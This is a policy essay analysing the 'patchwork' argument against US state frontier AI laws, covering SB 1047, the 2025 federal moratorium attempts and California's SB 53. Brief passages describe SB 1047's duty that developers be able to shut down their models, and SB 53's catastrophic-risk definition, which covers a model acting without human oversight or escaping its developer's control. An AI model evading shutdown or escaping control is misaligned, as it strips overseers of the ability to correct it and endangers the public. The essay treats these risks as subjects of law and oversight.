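# The regulatory patchwork argument against state frontier AI laws

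## What the patchwork argument claims, and its use against SB 1047

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that sets safety duties for the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI systems, usually called frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one. Opponents of these state laws include AI companies, trade groups and members of Congress from both parties, and they often object less to any particular duty than to a state imposing it. Their patchwork argument is that if every state writes its own rules, developers will face divergent and costly demands, so Congress alone should set the rules.

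Companies made much the same argument about data privacy long before frontier AI was a concern. The patchwork argument was first used prominently about frontier models in August 2024, against California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed the following month.

### The premises

One of the fuller versions is the R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, which the free-market think tank published in August 2025, when almost 50 AI bills were pending in California. Put together with what AI companies have told legislators, the argument runs roughly like this:

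1. States will write different rules.
2. Complying with many sets of rules costs more than complying with one.
3. The extra cost slows American AI development, or helps foreign rivals, above all China.
4. Developers sell frontier models across the whole country, and the gravest risks of those models are matters of national security.
5. So Congress alone should regulate frontier models, and the states should stay out.

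A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. The claim that states will write different rules is a forecast, and legislatures often copy one another instead. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine frontier AI frameworks. It found that the state bills agree on a core of duties (write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, reduce them) but disagree on definitions and on which companies to cover. This gives the forecast some support, though less than the word "patchwork" suggests.

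Complying with many sets of rules costs more than complying with one, almost by definition. The extra cost depends on how the rules differ, and may be small for a developer that follows the strictest version of each rule everywhere. For the claim about China to hold, the extra cost would also have to be large enough to change what a company builds, when that company already spends over $100 million on training a single model.

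The national security premise is a separate claim about who is competent to make the rules, and it does not depend on how many sets of rules there are. If defence against AI-assisted bioweapons is the federal government's job, it remains so even if only one state ever legislates and compliance is free. Much of what people said against SB 1047 in the name of avoiding a patchwork was in fact this argument.

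R Street's version of the argument also contains a tension. Alongside the patchwork, the think tank warns of a "California effect," in which companies follow California's rules everywhere because its market is so large, and one legislature ends up setting policy for the country. President Trump similarly warned, when he unveiled his AI Action Plan in July 2025, that without a federal standard the most restrictive state would rule. This may be a fair complaint about who gets a vote on the rules. But a company that follows California's rules in all fifty states is following one set of rules, and its burden comes from how strict they are. Evidence that California dominates is, if anything, evidence against the claim that companies face fifty competing rulebooks.

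The bigger gap is between the premises and the conclusion. If the first four claims are all true, one national rule would be better than many state rules. But in 2024 a state legislator in Sacramento could only choose between a state rule and no binding rule, and the premises don't establish which of those is better. A person can consistently prefer a federal law to state laws, and state laws to no law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, held roughly that view.

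The argument needs a further premise to get from "one national rule would be better" to "states should not act while there is none". One possible premise is that the state law, taken by itself, does more harm than good. That would support the conclusion, but it is an objection to the law's content and would apply equally to a federal law with the same content. Another is that Congress is about to act, so waiting would do little harm.

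A more interesting possibility is that state laws make a good federal law harder to pass, because states will fight to keep their own. But a patchwork, or the threat of one, could easily have the opposite effect and push Congress to act. Companies that would happily live with no rules may start asking for a national one as soon as states begin to legislate. In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), Tony Samp, the head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, predicted something similar, a "growing chorus" calling for federal legislation to avoid a patchwork.

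### Duplication, divergence and conflict

People use "patchwork" for three situations that cost a company very different amounts.

Duplication means that a company owes the same duty to more than one state. If two states each require a developer to publish its safety framework, the developer writes one document, posts it and sends the link to officials in both.

Divergence means the duties differ but a company can meet them all. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and California normally gives it 15 days. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

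Conflict means that obeying one law breaks another. SB 1047 would have made developers report safety incidents to California's attorney general. If a defence contract forbade a developer to disclose the same incident to anyone outside the federal government, the developer could not comply with both, however much it spent. To address such conflicts, the bill would have exempted products and services to the extent that its main duties "would strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract.

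Most of the disagreement concerns divergence. When deadlines differ, a developer can satisfy every state by meeting the shortest one, but often no single definition satisfies every state. If one state's list of reportable events omits something on another's and adds something of its own, the developer has to check each event against both lists, and every new state adds another list. This is tedious and costs money, but it is far from a conflict, and critics have to show a conflict to establish that state laws are unworkable rather than annoying.

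### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Congress can end any of these overlaps through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law overrides any state law that contradicts it, even if Congress never mentioned the states. Congress can also declare that only federal law will govern a subject.

How much state law a federal law preempts depends on how it is drafted. A federal floor sets a national minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids them to go further. Proponents of the patchwork argument need a ceiling, because under a floor each state could still add its own requirements. Some laws mix the two approaches. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but it lets California apply for a waiver and lets other states copy California's standards, so carmakers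 face at most two sets of standards.

Who would have to comply matters as much as what the rules say, and few developers would. California's present law and those modelled on it define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a developer of such models whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million. SB 1047 had no revenue test and instead combined the computing threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million.

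CSIS cited outside estimates, current to May 2026, that put only three known models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That must be an undercount, since developers seldom publish how much computing they use. Even so, CSIS says only a handful of firms can afford to work at this scale. R Street illustrates the burden of state rules with a start-up that has to pay lawyers each time it revises its privacy policy. Other AI bills may well hurt such firms, but a frontier law with these thresholds would not apply to them.

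### The privacy precedent

Both sides appeal to the history of privacy law. In 2018 California passed the country's first comprehensive consumer privacy law, and about twenty states have since passed laws that are similar in structure but differ in detail. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, and Wiener was still bringing up that failure in February 2026, in Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026).

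Opponents of state AI laws see this as the patchwork they warn about. A company with customers across the country has to keep track of about twenty statutes, and the federal law that was supposed to replace them never passed. Supporters respond that if California had waited for a federal law, it would have gone eight years without one. They add that technology companies threatened to leave the state over its privacy law and then stayed. In a November 2025 letter to congressional leaders, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) cited the privacy law as evidence that state regulation "can coexist with cutting edge innovation".

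The precedent of state privacy laws gives each side only partial support. It supports the forecast that state laws will differ, at least in the details, and weakens any plan that relies on Congress acting soon. It also suggests that state laws can get in the way of a federal one, which counts against their supporters. A federal privacy bill cleared its House committee in 2022 and then stalled, partly because Californians objected that it would override their own law. The precedent is a poor guide to the cost of frontier AI laws, because privacy laws bind thousands of ordinary businesses, while frontier laws bind a few very rich ones.

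### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, published an outline of his bill in September 2023 and introduced the full text in February 2024. After substantial amendments, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 in late August.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) targeted what it called critical harms. These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes committed by a model acting with little human supervision; and other harms of similar gravity. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted version. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether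 it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and the bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

The testing central to SB 1047 was not unusual by the standards of 2024. Wiener often pointed out that the largest developers had already promised to do it, both to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. But other parts of the bill went beyond what any other jurisdiction asked of frontier developers.

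The best-known duty, the shutdown duty, required a developer to be able, before training began, to promptly halt the training run, the model itself, and every copy or derivative under the developer's control. The protocol had to describe the conditions that would trigger a halt. Opponents called this a kill switch, and some believed it would extend to models already released for anyone to download. The final text does not support that reading, because it covers only models the developer controls.

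The bill would have applied to companies that rent out computing power as well as to developers. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Operators would have had to keep records of all this for seven years and be able to cut off the customer's access.

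From January 2026, SB 1047 would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, and give the attorney general the full version on request.

The European Union had just enacted its AI Act, reputedly the strictest AI law anywhere, without SB 1047's mandatory shutdown powers or duties on computing providers. According to CSIS, European legislators never considered these measures, not even those who wanted the most stringent rules. The AI Act also makes outside evaluation optional.

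SB 1047 is in one way a poor example of the patchwork problem, because in August 2024 no other state had a frontier AI law for it to differ from. A developer would have faced a single, demanding state rulebook, and an objection to that is about strictness. The patchwork argument has to rest on what other states would have done next. If they had passed their own audit rules, each under its own regulator, those rules would have been hard to reconcile, because an audit against California's regulations is of limited use in a state whose regulations require something else.

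The bill also did little to prepare for other laws on the same subject. It directed developers to "consider" guidance from federal standards bodies. It stated that it would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it, which is true of every state law even without such a clause. It also made its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so if Congress had later enacted the same duties without preempting California's, developers would have had to comply with both sets. The bill had no clause that counted meeting a federal standard as meeting the state one. California adopted such a clause a year later in the bill's successor, SB 53.

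### The case for leaving it to Congress

The argument for federal rules developed over about two weeks in August 2024 and was absent at the start. Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose and was then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She objected that the science of AI safety was immature, that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers, and that it would discourage developers from releasing open models. She mentioned her committee's jurisdiction over AI but did not claim that California should leave the matter to Congress.

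Wiener (2024) addressed the role of the states in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". It had passed no privacy or net neutrality law, and California had stepped in on both. The floppy disk remark is an exaggeration, since Lofgren herself had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. But that act organised federal research and led to a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Wiener was right on the point at issue, because the act placed no safety duties on developers.

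On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. According to Roll Call, their letter repeated earlier points about standards that weren't ready, open-source software and the state's economy. Four days later, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, who represented part of Silicon Valley, added the federal argument in a letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the state assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

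The two acknowledged that in Congress they had "acted vigorously" to protect California's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions from preemption. But they wrote that the federal interest is sometimes substantial enough that states should defer to "federal legislative efforts", and that SB 1047 was such a case. They observed that AI has international reach and that only the federal government can negotiate with other countries about it. They also worried about America's lead over China. Finally, they argued that California could not keep dangerous open models from its residents, because someone in another state could release the same models over the internet.

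The first of these reasons applies almost as well to privacy, since personal data also crosses borders and Washington negotiates with the European Union about it too. The point about open models is stronger. Wiener had already answered part of it: his bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, and few developers would stop doing business in the world's fifth largest economy to avoid it. A state can do little about a developer who does no business there and simply posts a model online, and a federal law would reach further, at least within the United States. But incomplete coverage doesn't make a state law worse than no law, and Lofgren and Eshoo wanted California to defer to federal efforts when no federal law was close to passing.

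OpenAI (2024) also made the argument on 21 August, in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The company wanted federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws". Kwon used the word "patchwork" once and named no other state law that SB 1047 might conflict with. Most of his letter concerned national security. He argued that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle the risk that AI might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and that states competing for the same few specialists would dilute that expertise. He also argued that decisions about open and closed models involve export controls, which are a federal matter.

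Kwon was content to leave other subjects, including bias in hiring and deepfakes, to the states. That division makes sense only if the argument rests on national security. State rules about hiring software can bind any employer that uses it, whereas SB 1047 would have bound a few laboratories and their suppliers. If the main problem were having many different state rules, there would be a stronger case for federal control of hiring software than of frontier AI.

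National security is a serious reason to prefer federal regulation. A state attorney general's office is poorly placed to judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, while the federal government has the necessary laboratories and security clearances. But SB 1047 would have required developers to do the testing. It would have created a state board to oversee the regulations, and it would not have stopped any federal agency from running its own tests.

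It is less clear which federal rules OpenAI had in mind. Kwon cited Biden's executive order and three bills in Congress that the company supported. As he described them, one bill gave congressional backing to the U.S. AI Safety Institute (a federal testing body the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), one widened access to research computing, one funded AI education, and none required developers to do anything. None of the bills became law in that Congress, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. OpenAI could not have known about the revocation in advance, but the text of the bills was available at the time.

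Wiener replied the same day. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes him as agreeing that "ideally Congress would handle this", but adding that Congress had not done so and that he was sceptical it would. He also said that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. That is slightly unfair, since Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing the safety duties, though he did not object to the duties themselves.

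### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 for reasons that had little to do with Congress. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he faulted the bill for selecting models by size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

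Newsom mostly agreed with Wiener on the federal question. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it was based on evidence and science. He mentioned the guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was developing and promised to work with federal partners. He did not complain about differing state laws or the cost of complying with several at once.

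Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reasons rejected the federal argument that some opponents had made for a veto. Although the argument may have influenced him privately, he had just signed more than a dozen other AI bills, which suggests he did not think states should stay out of AI. Lofgren still said, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024), that the issue belonged at the federal level and that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Wiener complained of Congress's "continuing paralysis" in a statement on the veto that Roll Call quoted, and the lack of federal frontier legislation in the two years since supports him.

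### The California Report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to advise the state on what to do instead. Li had publicly opposed the bill. The group published its final advice on 17 June 2025.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) did not argue for or against any particular bill. They accepted much of the opponents' case about the patchwork, writing that differing rules burden developers and that harmonisation across jurisdictions is "critical to reducing compliance burdens". But they did not conclude that states should wait. They held that a state has a basic obligation to keep its citizens safe, and that carefully targeted laws could meet it while staying in line with rules in other states and abroad,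 where the European Union, Britain and China were also beginning to set standards for frontier AI.

They also attached the condition that state policy should keep open "critical pathways for federal action that provide a comparable degree of protection to consumers". On this view, a federal law may replace the state law only if it protects people about as well, so a law that merely displaces the state law would not qualify.

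Bommasani and colleagues directly answered the gap in the patchwork argument by treating overlap between laws as a drafting problem that legislators can reduce while they legislate. They left open how states would align their rules. One state has to go first and the others have to copy it, and no state can make another do so. They also didn't settle who decides whether a federal standard is comparable. Alignment was a fairly optimistic hope when they wrote. Legislators in Illinois and New York were considering frontier bills that included annual third-party audits, and California's own audit requirement had failed with SB 1047.

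Newsom followed the advice when he signed SB 53 that September. His *SB 53 Signing Message* credited the working group with providing a roadmap for regulating frontier AI. He wrote that if national standards came to match or exceed California's protections, the state would need to align its rules with them so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements".

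## The 2025 proposals for a moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025, while the California working group was writing its advice, opponents of state AI laws took the patchwork argument to Congress. They asked for a moratorium, a ban on enforcing such laws for a fixed period. This was a much broader request than in 2024, when they had asked one state to drop one bill. The version that passed the House covered nearly every kind of AI for ten years.

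### OpenAI's request

In March 2025 OpenAI responded to a White House call for ideas on AI policy. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, asked for relief from the "781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in state legislatures. He thought this patchwork could slow innovation and cause America to lose its lead.

Lehane's request was much narrower than that number suggests. Companies that joined a partnership with the Commerce Department would get protection from state rules "that focus on frontier model security". His only example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. In a footnote, Lehane acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress.

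The partnership was to be "purely voluntary". OpenAI's 2024 letter had asked for federal policies in place of state ones, but Lehane's proposal would have let a developer avoid binding state safety rules by agreeing to cooperate with a federal agency, without being bound by any federal rule instead. The plan included testing on secure federal premises, so the government might have learned a good deal, but only from what companies chose to show it.

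Lehane also argued that state laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American developers than Chinese ones. That is probably true, but a federal safety law would have much the same problem unless Congress was willing to ban the foreign models.

### The House text

In May, House Republicans put a moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025) that "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states," though he doubted the ban would get through Senate procedure.

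The provision, as reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred state and local governments for ten years after enactment from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems entered into interstate commerce". The ban would have covered both existing and new laws, though legislatures could still have passed new ones.

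The moratorium exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, for instance by speeding up permits, provided they imposed no special requirements on AI in areas such as design, performance, documentation and civil liability.

Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, an analysis for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, read the text as also sparing generally applicable laws, meaning those that treat AI like any comparable technology. This is doubtful because the words about generally applicable laws are part of the second exception, and a law had to meet all of that exception's conditions, including the one about helping AI. An ordinary consumer protection statute doesn't have that purpose. A court might well have held that such a statute does not "regulate" AI in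 the first place, but states would have had to litigate the question.

The definitions were also broad. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". This would seem to include credit scoring. Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void an Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI in hiring and a Utah law that makes some businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with AI, and might void part of Texas's general privacy law. Republicans had sponsored the Utah and Texas laws.

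The moratorium's effect on frontier bills was much clearer. Haykel concluded that both the House text and the first Senate version would curb laws like SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) named SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act, and a Republican legislator's bill in Michigan as the most significant frontier bills that summer. All three would have made large developers publish safety protocols, a documentation requirement that the moratorium ruled out. None was law yet, and Wiener proposed the publication duty in SB 53 only in July, about a week after the moratorium failed.

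### Broadband money and the Senate vote

Republicans were passing the budget through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose. A ban on state regulation is hard to present as a budget measure, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal funding.

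Cruz used the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet access. According to Roll Call (2025), his text of 5 June added $500 million for AI infrastructure and required states to pause their AI rules to be eligible. How much a state could lose was less clear. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the text let the Commerce Department "deobligate" grants it had already awarded to a state that did not comply. On that reading, a state that enforced an AI law risked losing its share of the whole fund.

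Cruz revised the text on 25 June and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would now lose access only to the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed, saying Cruz was still holding $42 billion "hostage" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025).

If the narrower reading was right, tying the moratorium to funding undid much of its original purpose, because a state could turn down the money and keep its laws. The states most likely to do so were presumably those with the most ambitious AI laws, such as California, so developers would still have faced the rules that worried them most. But Alvarez (2025) argued in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that the revised text still amounted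 to a blanket ban.

The last version came on Sunday 29 June, when Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had been one of the moratorium's leading critics. The deal cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of people's voices and likenesses. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the exemptions would probably fail to protect the laws they were written for, and expected a lot of litigation over the burden test. A law that requires AI companies to block abusive images burdens them on purpose, so a judge would have to decide how much burden is undue.

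Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and, with Cantwell, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July. According to MeriTalk, Cruz himself voted for it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill later that day, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

The 99 to 1 vote shows that this version of the moratorium, which had no federal protections attached, had lost even its sponsor's support by the end. It doesn't prove that almost nobody in the Senate wanted to preempt state AI laws, though people often cite it as proof. Cruz had spent weeks trying to pass the moratorium and plainly still wanted one, since he promised to bring it back. Once the deal collapsed, the provision was going to lose, and senators had little reason to go on record for it. Alvarez, who opposed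 the moratorium, also attributed the defeat to how Cruz had drafted it to fit the reconciliation rules.

### What the opponents objected to

The most common objection was that the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. Alvarez noted that Congress would have created no minimum standard or oversight body. The House text therefore lacked the single national rule that proponents of the patchwork argument want.

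Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made a similar objection in a New York Times op-ed in June 2025. He called a ten-year ban too blunt for a technology changing so fast, and wanted Congress to set a federal transparency standard for frontier developers, which could then supersede state laws. He opposed the moratorium even though he accepted the case for uniform rules and his company, one of the few that frontier laws bind, would have gained from them.

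Forty state attorneys general opposed the ban, and a bipartisan group of them called it "sweeping and wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" in a letter quoted in MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025). The same article describes a letter opposing the ban from 260 state legislators across all 50 states, and another from 17 Republican governors. The letters show that opposition extended beyond Democratic states, but they are weak evidence about the cost of state laws because officials can be expected to defend their own powers.

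Republicans had several reasons to oppose a measure from their own party. Axios (2025) reported that some senators valued their own states' AI laws and did not want to risk popular internet grants. Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, worried that the moratorium would invalidate the state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. She said the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass online child safety and privacy laws before blocking state laws. The governors cited laws in Utah and Arkansas.

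The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, told Republican senators in a memo that the federal government should not block state AI regulation for ten years while Congress "does not fully understand the implications". The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester quoted the memo.

Hardly any of this dispute was about frontier models. The state laws that Republicans wanted to save dealt with singers' voices, children and deepfakes. OpenAI had asked for protection from frontier security rules, and a ban limited to those rules would have left the ELVIS Act in place. Supporters instead targeted nearly all state AI law, which seems to have lost them votes that a narrower bill might have kept.

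### Thierer's case for preemption

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who co-wrote the article on California's influence discussed above, presented the supporters' case to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. He urged Congress either to try a moratorium again or to preempt particular kinds of state law, listing frontier models first (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

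His two main arguments were that state rules for frontier developers impose costs on the whole country while benefiting only the regulating state, and that state officials lack the expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. He wanted CAISI, the federal testing body, and its parent agency to oversee the safety of frontier models, and suggested that Congress give them more authority and money.

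The spillover argument is a good reason for a national rule, but it accounts less well for the benefits of state laws, which also cross state lines. If a California law prevents an AI-assisted attack, people in Ohio are safer too. Thierer assumed rather than showed that the costs are larger than the benefits. His point about expertise is stronger against a law that has state officials judge whether a model is safe than against one that requires developers to publish what they do.

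Thierer's argument about definitions was more convincing. Laws on AI in hiring, lending or housing depend on terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision", and if dozens of states define these differently, a company has to classify the same product again in each state. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, was himself worried about the law, and he supported the moratorium to "give Congress a chance" to write a national solution. Thierer also quoted the Democratic governors of Connecticut and New York voicing concern about differing state rules.

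Polis's hope depends on how Congress would use the pause. A pause might give Congress time to legislate carefully, but it would also remove the pressure from state laws. Thierer suggested that Congress could consider light federal rules at the same time, including transparency requirements, but he did not make preemption depend on them.

Parts of the industry openly wanted no new rules. In a November 2025 TechCrunch article, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that a patchwork would "slow us in the race against China". Nathan Leamer, who runs the group's advocacy arm, confirmed that it supported preemption even without new federal consumer protections. He thought existing fraud and product liability laws were enough, and that courts could deal with harms after they happened.

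Leamer's position is reasonable for a defective chatbot, but it works poorly for the harms that frontier laws address. A lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack comes too late for the victims, and the damages could exceed what the developer can pay. The position also depends on general state liability law staying in force, which the House text had left uncertain.

### Counting the bills

Thierer told the subcommittee that the danger of a patchwork was real because "more than 1,000 AI-related bills" were pending across the country. Supporters of preemption cited this number constantly in 2025. The number is roughly accurate as a count of bills, but it is a very poor measure of what AI developers had to comply with.

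MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for business clients, counted 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025 and 136 enacted by 21 November, or about 12% (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Its definition of "AI-related" is deliberately wide and covers study committees, driverless cars, facial recognition and spending to attract AI investment. It also covers "right to compute" bills, which protect people's access to computing power and which Thierer recommended to the states in the same testimony. New York and several other states introduce many proposals as matching bills, one in each chamber, and MultiState counted each New York pair as two introductions.

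MultiState then read the 136 enacted laws and asked whether each put a mandate on a private company that develops AI (a developer) or uses it in its business (a deployer). Sorted by its categories, with SB 53 on its own line, the laws look like this:

| Main effect of the law | Laws enacted in 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 |
| Regulates only government use of AI | 19 |
| Contains no mandate, such as a law setting up a task force | 26 |
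| Puts duties on businesses that use AI | 16 |
| Puts duties on developers of AI other than frontier models | 9 |
| Puts duties on frontier developers | 1 |
| **Total** | **136** |

The first three rows add up to 110 laws, or 81%, with no mandate on private developers or deployers. This study is almost certainly the source of the 69% figure that circulated that autumn. The TechCrunch article cited "a recent study" which found that 69% of the year's state AI laws put no requirements on AI developers. MultiState's own newsletter printed "110 of 136 or 69%", an arithmetic error, but its full report has the correct percentage.

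Even the 81% figure needs some care. MultiState acknowledged that a few of the deepfake laws do bind companies. One in Texas requires AI apps and websites to take down sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request, yet it is not among the 26 laws the firm lists as containing private mandates. Seven legislatures were also still in session. On the other hand, the figure covers duties on deployers as well as developers. Ten of the 136 laws, about 7%, were mainly aimed at developers, and one of those is an Oregon law that bars nonhumans from using the title of nurse.

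Only SB 53 concerned frontier models. The RAISE Act had passed New York's legislature and was waiting for the governor's decision. Michigan also had a bill, and The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) mentions similar ones in Massachusetts and Illinois, so five states had frontier proposals at some stage. Of the three that Phillips-Robins and Singer compared, only Michigan's required annual outside audits, and only New York's barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but a developer could have complied with all three at once.

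A supporter could fairly reply that the argument was always a forecast, and that a bill that fails one year can pass the next. State activity was growing, up from 635 bills and 99 laws in 2024. But the sweeping laws that Thierer feared were doing badly even without action by Congress. In 2025 no state enacted a new algorithmic discrimination law like Colorado's, Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that came closest, and Colorado postponed its own law to June 2026. Thierer's better point was that one or two large states can set the rules for everyone, which a count of bills doesn't measure.

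### The defence bill

The second attempt came in November. On the 18th, Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025), and suggested putting it into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so a provision attached to it can become law without a separate vote. But the bill does not go through reconciliation, so supporters would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

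The negotiators never published a text. Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* on 24 November that the wording was still secret and guessed that it might resemble the provision the Senate had removed in July. TechCrunch's source said that negotiators were considering leaving child safety and transparency to the states. MultiState expected something narrower than the summer's moratorium, aimed at laws like SB 53. Since SB 53 is largely a transparency law, these last two accounts implied different outcomes for it, and outsiders could not tell whether SB 53, then the only frontier law, would have survived.

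Those who had opposed a moratorium in the summer did so again. More than 200 lawmakers and nearly 40 attorneys general signed letters against it. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called a moratorium a "subsidy to Big Tech", and the Republican governors of Utah and Arkansas also criticised it. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders told TechCrunch that the patchwork complaint was overblown, because AI companies already comply with tougher European rules and most industries cope with differing state laws. They believed the companies' real aim was to avoid accountability. They may be right about the motive, but it does not affect whether fifty sets of rules would be costly.

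Congressional leaders left preemption out of the defence bill in early December, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would "look for other places" to put it. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws later that month. A three-year preemption was then proposed in Congress in 2026.

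## California's SB 53 and its deference to federal rules

Between the two attempts in Congress to block state AI laws, California enacted the country's first law on frontier models. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Wiener drew on advice from the governor's working group, which had told the state to legislate but leave room for federal rules that offer similar protection.

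SB 53 lets developers meet federal standards in place of the state's own rules, but only for reporting safety incidents. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked for a much broader provision, under which a developer could have satisfied California's requirements by signing a European code or an agreement with a federal agency.

### What the law requires

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 instead lets the developer decide what is safe enough to release, but requires it to publish how it decides. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists other parts of SB 1047 that Wiener left out, including the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits, and fines that could have reached 30% of the cost of the computing used to train a model.

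SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

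Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they handle these risks. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for treating a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards the developer then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of models used only internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

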